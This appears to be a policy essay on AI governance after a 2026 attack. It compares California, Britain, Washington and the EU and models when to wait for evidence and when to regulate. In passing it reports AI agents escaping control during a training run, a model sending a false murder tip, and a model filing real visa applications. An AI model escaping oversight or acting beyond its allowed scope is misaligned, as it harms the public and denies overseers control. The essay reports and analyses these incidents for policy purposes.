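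The attack explains when Newsom acted, but much of what he proposed came from years of research and drafting by academics, legislators and donor-funded organisations. Outside audits and the kill switch were already in SB 1047. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised the state, had argued for years that governments should license private organisations to regulate AI. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, and the recommendations include a remedy for that problem.

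None of it is law yet. Newsom wanted legislators to act before he left office and told reporters that the new rules would otherwise come five or six months later, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). By 2 December a special session looked unlikely, legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Every bill from the old session had lapsed, and the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December, then adjourn until 4 January. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on 4 January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

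### The view that the proposals go too far

Newsom made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that it might curtail innovation that benefits the public. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local after the attack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants federal regulation, which would set the same rules for every state.

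Other critics think the incidents were less serious than the response to them. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a polemical newsletter article, points out that a spam filter caught the false murder tip an Anthropic model sent to a Philadelphia website, and that OpenAI's agents altered no public-facing content on Wikimedia's sites. The article tends to play down the attack on Hugging Face, which was a real break-in, but it is right that the public hears about failures and seldom about how often systems work. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand test runs, but in a hundred million they would suggest that the controls usually hold. A reporting law could ask for the total number of runs as well as the number of failures.

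The shutdown power could also cause harm. Suppose an official orders Arden, the imaginary frontier developer, to switch off a model because its agents seem to be escaping control. If the warning is false, every hospital and business that relies on the model loses it needlessly. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations try to limit this danger by requiring officials to have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and to choose the least restrictive measure that works. Arden could ask a court to suspend the order, but the order would take effect first.

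A shutdown order also has no effect on a model that people have already downloaded. Wiener concedes that countless such models are freely available, many from overseas. Strict rules for companies in California might therefore push some customers towards models that nobody can switch off. A badly drafted limit on using AI to design AI would slow safety work too, because researchers have begun to use automated agents to find safety fixes as well as to build more capable models.

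Supporters can answer that a narrow emergency power does little harm if officials never need it, and that the alternative is relying on a company to stop its own experiment. According to the complaint against OpenAI, an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and the run continued for another two hours after staff software detected the escape within minutes. If that account is accurate, it supports requiring developers to have a working shutdown procedure. The case for letting officials in Sacramento operate it is weaker, since they would learn of such an event much later than the company.

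Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group before joining the company, welcomed the recommendations' emphasis on independent evaluation. Such support from an AI company may mean that the ideas are practical, or that a large developer expects to afford compliance costs that a smaller rival could not.

### Britain's testing without a law

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Over the same period, its AI Security Institute became one of the world's strongest public testers of AI. Britain's science department runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

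Lack of evidence is therefore an unlikely reason for the delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. Britain also depends on American companies for voluntary access to their models, which gives ministers a reason not to antagonise them.

The institute may still have improved policy without a new law. Developers fixed weaknesses that it found before release, and ministers may have concluded from its work that cooperation achieves more than legal requirements. Outsiders cannot check whether ministers concluded this, because much of the institute's advice to them is private. Its clearest measurable effect on government has been more money for testing.

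### Washington's return to incident reporting

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report its plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal policy no longer includes the reporting duty, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

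The new administration then discouraged states from filling the gap. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it warned that states with "burdensome" AI rules could lose federal money, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom had big plans to regulate AI. Trump said* (2025).

Evidence of new AI capabilities seems to have changed the government's approach in 2026. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI hacking skills and a voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models. Two days later Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, opened a hearing by praising the order and describing a model judged too dangerous to release (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His remarks connect the order with a developer's voluntary disclosure,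 but they do not show what persuaded the president.

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord on AI safety (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In October, Anthropic made a further voluntary disclosure that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response, which came within days. A new White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for doing so. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

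Twenty-one months after cancelling a compulsory reporting duty, the federal government was thus asking for some of the same kinds of information, without a new law to enforce the request. Older laws cover only part of the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour in a test if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

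Several proposals in Congress would go further. One would require companies to report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight. Another would impose a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act. Amodei has called for compulsory independent audits before a model's release. By December 2026, Congress had not passed into law any of the bills that the incidents prompted.

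### Europe's rules before its regulators

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and built much of its capacity afterwards. The Act created work for the AI Office and called for the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the international safety report. Research therefore shaped the details of the European rules more than it helped bring them about.

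Hendrix (2026) reported in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers* that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission has since sent its first requests for information, but it is too early to tell whether the answers will lead to a safer model or a fine.

The Hugging Face attack was an early test of the European system. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident, which California had not required it to report. GovAI points out that the European rules still do not require an independent investigation, so officials may have to rely on the company's account of the causes.

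Europe also provides the clearest case of missing capacity holding back a rule. When the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, it argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Businesses had also lobbied for a delay, so the missing standards may have been partly a convenient reason. But they were missing, and a company cannot easily follow a rule on accuracy when nobody has agreed how to measure it.

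### Comparing the four governments

| | Research base | Disclosure duty | Expert body | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Universities, AI companies and donor-funded groups | SB 53 since January 2026, with a high threshold for incidents | Temporary expert panels; a small team proposed at Cal OES | Developers must follow their own frameworks; state standards and shutdown powers only recommended |
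| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute and universities | None for frontier models | AI Security Institute | None for frontier models, and no bill |
| US federal government | NIST, national laboratories and universities | Duty of 2023 revoked in 2025; voluntary practices since October 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None for frontier models; voluntary accord and pending bills |
| European Union | Universities and the experts who drafted the Code | AI Act since August 2025 | AI Office | AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |

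Britain built a strong expert body but did not pass a binding AI law within a few years, while the EU passed one without having such a body first. The US federal reporting duty rested on an executive order and lasted less than 15 months.

These four cases cannot show how much capacity usually changes policy, because the governments differ in too many other ways, including their politics and whether the main developers are based there. The cases are also not independent, since all four governments were dealing with the same few companies, the same attack and some of the same experts, and the EU and California could learn from British test results that neither had paid for. The cases also do not show that any of the new rules has reduced harm, because the oldest incident-reporting duty still in force is less than two years old.

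The largest gap in the California record concerns confidential information. Cal OES helped to develop the November recommendations and may have read confidential incident reports from developers. Its first annual summary of these reports is due in 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). If the summary shows that developers reported no incidents in 2026, such reports cannot have shaped the recommendations. The question will remain open if developers did report some, because the summary will leave out the details needed to match a report with a proposal.

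## When to gather more evidence and when to act

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wanted more evidence. Two years later, after an attack that fell below the narrower law's reporting threshold, his agencies recommended stronger rules. Nobody knew in 2024 what would happen, though the delay may look like a mistake in hindsight. Whether waiting made sense depended on how much the state could expect to learn, how much harm might occur in the meantime, and whether officials would act on bad news.

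### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described two obstacles to governing a new technology. At first a government lacks information, because nobody can foresee most of the effects until many people use the technology. Later it lacks power, because people have come to depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. Slow lawmaking makes this dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the "pacing problem", meaning that the way legal institutions are built prevents them from keeping up with technology.

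*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. Such rules work only if governments can undo their mistakes. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, nobody could easily rebuild the early internet once its weak security had spread around the world.

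In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping other options open has value in itself when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Economists call this quasi-option value (*Metis AI* (2026) gives a short account). In the AI debate, this argument can support waiting to regulate, because a rule may be hard to repeal, or acting early, because a downloaded model is impossible to recall.

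### A small model of waiting

Suppose legislators are considering a rule against one AI risk. Let *p* be the chance that the risk is serious, *C* the cost of a rule that prevents it, and *D* the damage if the risk is serious and no rule is ever adopted. If they decide now, they can adopt the rule or accept the expected damage, so their lowest expected cost is min(*C*, *pD*).

They could instead pay *K* for research that shows whether the risk is serious. If it is, society suffers damage *H* while waiting, and officials then act on the finding with probability *u*. The expected cost of waiting is:

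*p*[*u*(*C* + *H*) + (1 − *u*)*D*] + *K*

Suppose *p* = 0.2 and, in billions of dollars, *C* = 10, *D* = 100, *H* = 20 and *K* = 1. Deciding now costs 10, because the rule is cheaper than the expected damage of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If officials are certain to act on a bad finding, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (10 + 20) + 1 = 7. The information is therefore worth 3 after subtracting the cost of the research.

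If officials have an even chance of acting on the findings, waiting costs 14. Waiting and acting now cost the same when *u* is about 0.79. Nobody has measured *u* for AI policy, but the American cities dropped most of the messages they had tested, which gives little reason to assume that *u* is that high. Raising *u* by ten percentage points lowers the cost of waiting by 1.4, more than the research costs. An office that can act on findings may therefore be a better investment than another study.

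Delay can also cancel the benefit of research. If *H* is 40, waiting costs 11 even when officials are certain to act. Entrenchment, which Collingridge described, can have a similar effect by making the rule more expensive later. In the model, the rule costs the same later, but if it would cost 25 by the time the research was finished, waiting would be no cheaper than acting at once.

Another assumption in the model is that research settles the question. If research detects only 80% of serious risks, waiting costs 9.8 even if officials act on every warning. False alarms about one in ten harmless risks would raise the cost to 10.6. Research can be expected to miss some dangers because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a system can work well for a long time before it fails badly. They note that nine successful launches had made engineers less attentive to safety warnings before the Challenger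 space shuttle exploded in 1986.

The example also assumes that the rule works fully, which makes early action look too attractive. If the rule prevented only half the damage that would otherwise occur after its adoption, adopting it now would cost 20, the same as doing nothing. Waiting would cost 15 if officials were certain to act, because they would bear the rule's cost only when they needed it.

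Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on *p*, since they argued in their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such estimates are groundless. But the model can show how much disagreement about *p* matters. If *u* is 0.5, waiting is the best choice in the model for any *p* between about 3% and 14%. Doing nothing is best below that range, and adopting the rule now is best above it. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 12% should therefore both wait. Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude can support all three choices, and the model cannot determine which estimate is right.

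### Research alongside a rule

Legislators can also adopt the rule and fund the research now, then repeal the rule if the risk turns out to be harmless. Suppose repeal would save half the rule's cost. This policy costs *C* + *K*, or 11, minus the expected saving from repeal. If officials always repeal an unnecessary rule, that saving is 0.8 × 5 = 4.

| Policy | Officials always act on findings | Half the time | Never |
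|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now, no research | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Research first, then decide | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Rule now, with research alongside | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Officials who ignore research do far less damage when the rule is already in place. But they may be slower to repeal a rule than to adopt one, especially if companies or auditors profit from it. With these numbers, research alongside the rule is worth funding as long as officials repeal an unnecessary rule more than a quarter of the time.

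The policy is less attractive if the danger is unlikely. If *p* were 5%, the expected loss from doing nothing would be 5, compared with at least 6.25 from adopting the rule with research. The expected loss from research alone would be between 2.5 and 6, depending on whether officials acted.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap on how fast a company can scale up its technology, which a regulator raises or holds as it learns. The paper distinguishes learning by doing, when people discover a technology's effects by using more of it, from learning by waiting, when effects appear with time. In its model, the cap gives the best guaranteed result even when the regulator does not know how the company learns or how far the company's interests differ from society's, and the regulator has no reason to abandon the policy later. In practice, a regulator would still have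 to measure the scale of an AI system and enforce the cap.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go on sale at once or needs a limited trial, then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it. A trial keeps the danger small while people learn about the system, but it won't reveal harms that appear only when millions of people use it.

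*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a comparable case for companies adopting AI. A pilot project keeps a company's options open, as waiting does, but also teaches it how to use the technology. The pilot is worth paying for only if the company will make a real decision afterwards. A disclosure duty similarly gives officials practice at reading reports before they need to enforce anything stricter. That practice is less useful if they have already ruled out stricter rules.

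### Tobacco, oil and the demand for proof

Some people who demand more evidence have an interest in delay. Bommasani and colleagues quote a tobacco executive who wrote that "doubt is our product". Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally linked the two in 1964, but the largest tobacco manufacturers did not settle with the states until 1998. Their payments over the next 25 years came to an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion.

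Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

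Casper and colleagues fear that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy will serve the same purpose. They quote three appeals for caution and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The passages are hard to tell apart. But the similarity proves little about the letter, because an honest sceptic and a paid one may use the same words.

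Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. It argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues consider its milestones, such as a list of risks and a blueprint for responding to them, too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. They also report that five of the 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had business ties that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

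The two sides now agree on more than this dispute suggests. The California report, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, accepts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and notes that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also recommends the disclosure and outside checks that Casper and colleagues want. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from around the world called for similar reporting by frontier developers. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should come before substantive rules, which even Casper and colleagues would sometimes postpone.

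The tobacco comparison fits AI only in part. By 1964 research had largely established that smoking was dangerous, so the later delay was a case of low *u*. But informed people still disagree in good faith about whether AI could escape human control. Bommasani and colleagues also say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. The oil case is a better argument for disclosure duties. Academic scientists had published projections similar to the industry's, and these would have been harder to dismiss if the public had known that the industry's own researchers agreed.

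A company can also influence a decision without hiding anything. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they submit. An office with two specialists is especially vulnerable, and requiring more documents could make the problem worse unless the office also gets more staff.

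### The case against extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about governments overreacting. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers may justify banning some products. They argue that the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger its justification should be. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it relies on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

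A disclosure law that a legislature has debated and passed is fairly ordinary by this test. An executive order banning downloadable models would be extraordinary in all three ways. The shutdown power recommended in California falls between the two, because legislators would have to approve it but officials could use it before anyone was hurt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would achieve much. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium made the task easier. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to control which models companies release and perhaps what researchers publish. In the model, such a rule imposes a heavy burden and prevents only part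 of the damage, which makes early action less attractive. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative, resilience, also depends on competent government. Legislators have to fund it, and agencies have to cooperate and pass on warnings quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US record on this "underwhelming", and they say the US government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people with very different views of AI support. That is a reason to assume a low *u*, and so a reason not to wait. They could reply that the same government would have to run any system of licences. This reply is strong against a complicated licensing system, but weaker against a simple rule that a court could enforce.

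### If AI advances faster than capacity

The longer research takes, the more damage can build up. Suppose the research in the model takes a year and *H* reaches 20 by the end. If damage accumulates at a steady rate, the research can overrun by nine months before waiting loses its advantage, even if officials are certain to act. If the rate of damage doubles every six months, that margin shrinks to less than four months. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when a risk spreads exponentially, delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action. It adds that full information may arrive only after intervention has become less effective.

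Whether safety research can keep up depends on how productive it is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) models this for a single AI company in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The company must keep the monthly chance of losing control of its AI below about 1%. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the company can add at most 12 months of delay, for a total of 30, so that a rival does not overtake it.

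Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would therefore have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months using all the company's computing power. If research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, and the company would have to break one of the limits.

At the lowest productivity for which Gan finds a workable plan, the company does safety research first, then develops its models using only part of its computing power, which has grown much larger by then. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures are not forecasts, because they come from a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. But they suggest that time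 helps only if somebody uses it for productive research.

Whether faster AI progress calls for more caution depends partly on how regulators learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if AI's potential damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption while society learns about the risks. But Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators learn about harms only when people use AI, slower adoption also delays the learning. This argument against slowing adoption is stronger when people can stop using a system that proves harmful, so it applies better to a faulty hiring tool than to a model that is hard to withdraw because thousands of people have downloaded it.

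### What "no regret" leaves out

Decision theorists measure regret by comparing the cost of a choice with the cost of what someone who knew the truth would have chosen. In the original example, someone who knew the risk was harmless would do nothing, at no cost, and someone who knew it was serious would adopt the rule at once, at a cost of 10.

| Policy | Regret if the risk is harmless | Regret if it is serious |
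|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 90 |
| Rule now, no research | 10 | 0 |
| Research first, and officials act | 1 | 21 |
| Research first, and officials do not act | 1 | 91 |
| Rule now, with research and repeal if unnecessary | 6 | 1 |

Every policy in the table carries some regret. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that research and transparency are "no regret" is nearly true if the alternative is doing nothing, because a government can lose at most the cost of the research. But if the government would otherwise have adopted a rule, choosing research instead can lead to very large losses.

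Even small demands on staff time matter when few people can do the work. A specialist who spends a day reading routine reports cannot spend it testing a model, and a legislature that spends a session on disclosure has less time for liability or security. Supporters can reply that the work also trains people, so some of that time builds future capacity. This is convincing if the trained people stay in the field.

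*K* should also include compliance costs. In the original example, where officials are certain to act, doing research first is still the better choice only if research and compliance together cost less than 4. For the largest developers, compliance costs are probably small compared with the risks. But they recur every year, so legislators should be willing to drop a required report that nobody uses.

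The most serious omission is the risk that a government will accept disclosure in place of a stronger rule. The first US regulation of tobacco, in 1966, required a single line on each cigarette packet warning that smoking might be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning and fought a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules then overrode the states' attempts to go further.

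The model can be used to estimate roughly how likely this substitution must be for disclosure to do more harm than good. Suppose a disclosure law works like the research in the original example and officials have an even chance of acting on what they learn. The expected cost is then 14, which is 6 lower than doing nothing but 4 higher than adopting the stronger rule now. The disclosure law therefore helps on balance if the chance that it displaces a stronger rule is below 60%.

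California's SB 53 did not stop the governor's agencies from recommending stricter rules a year later, which is mildly reassuring. A weak federal disclosure law that overrode state laws would be more like the tobacco warning. Congress could reduce the danger by letting states go further and deciding in advance which findings would trigger a stronger rule.
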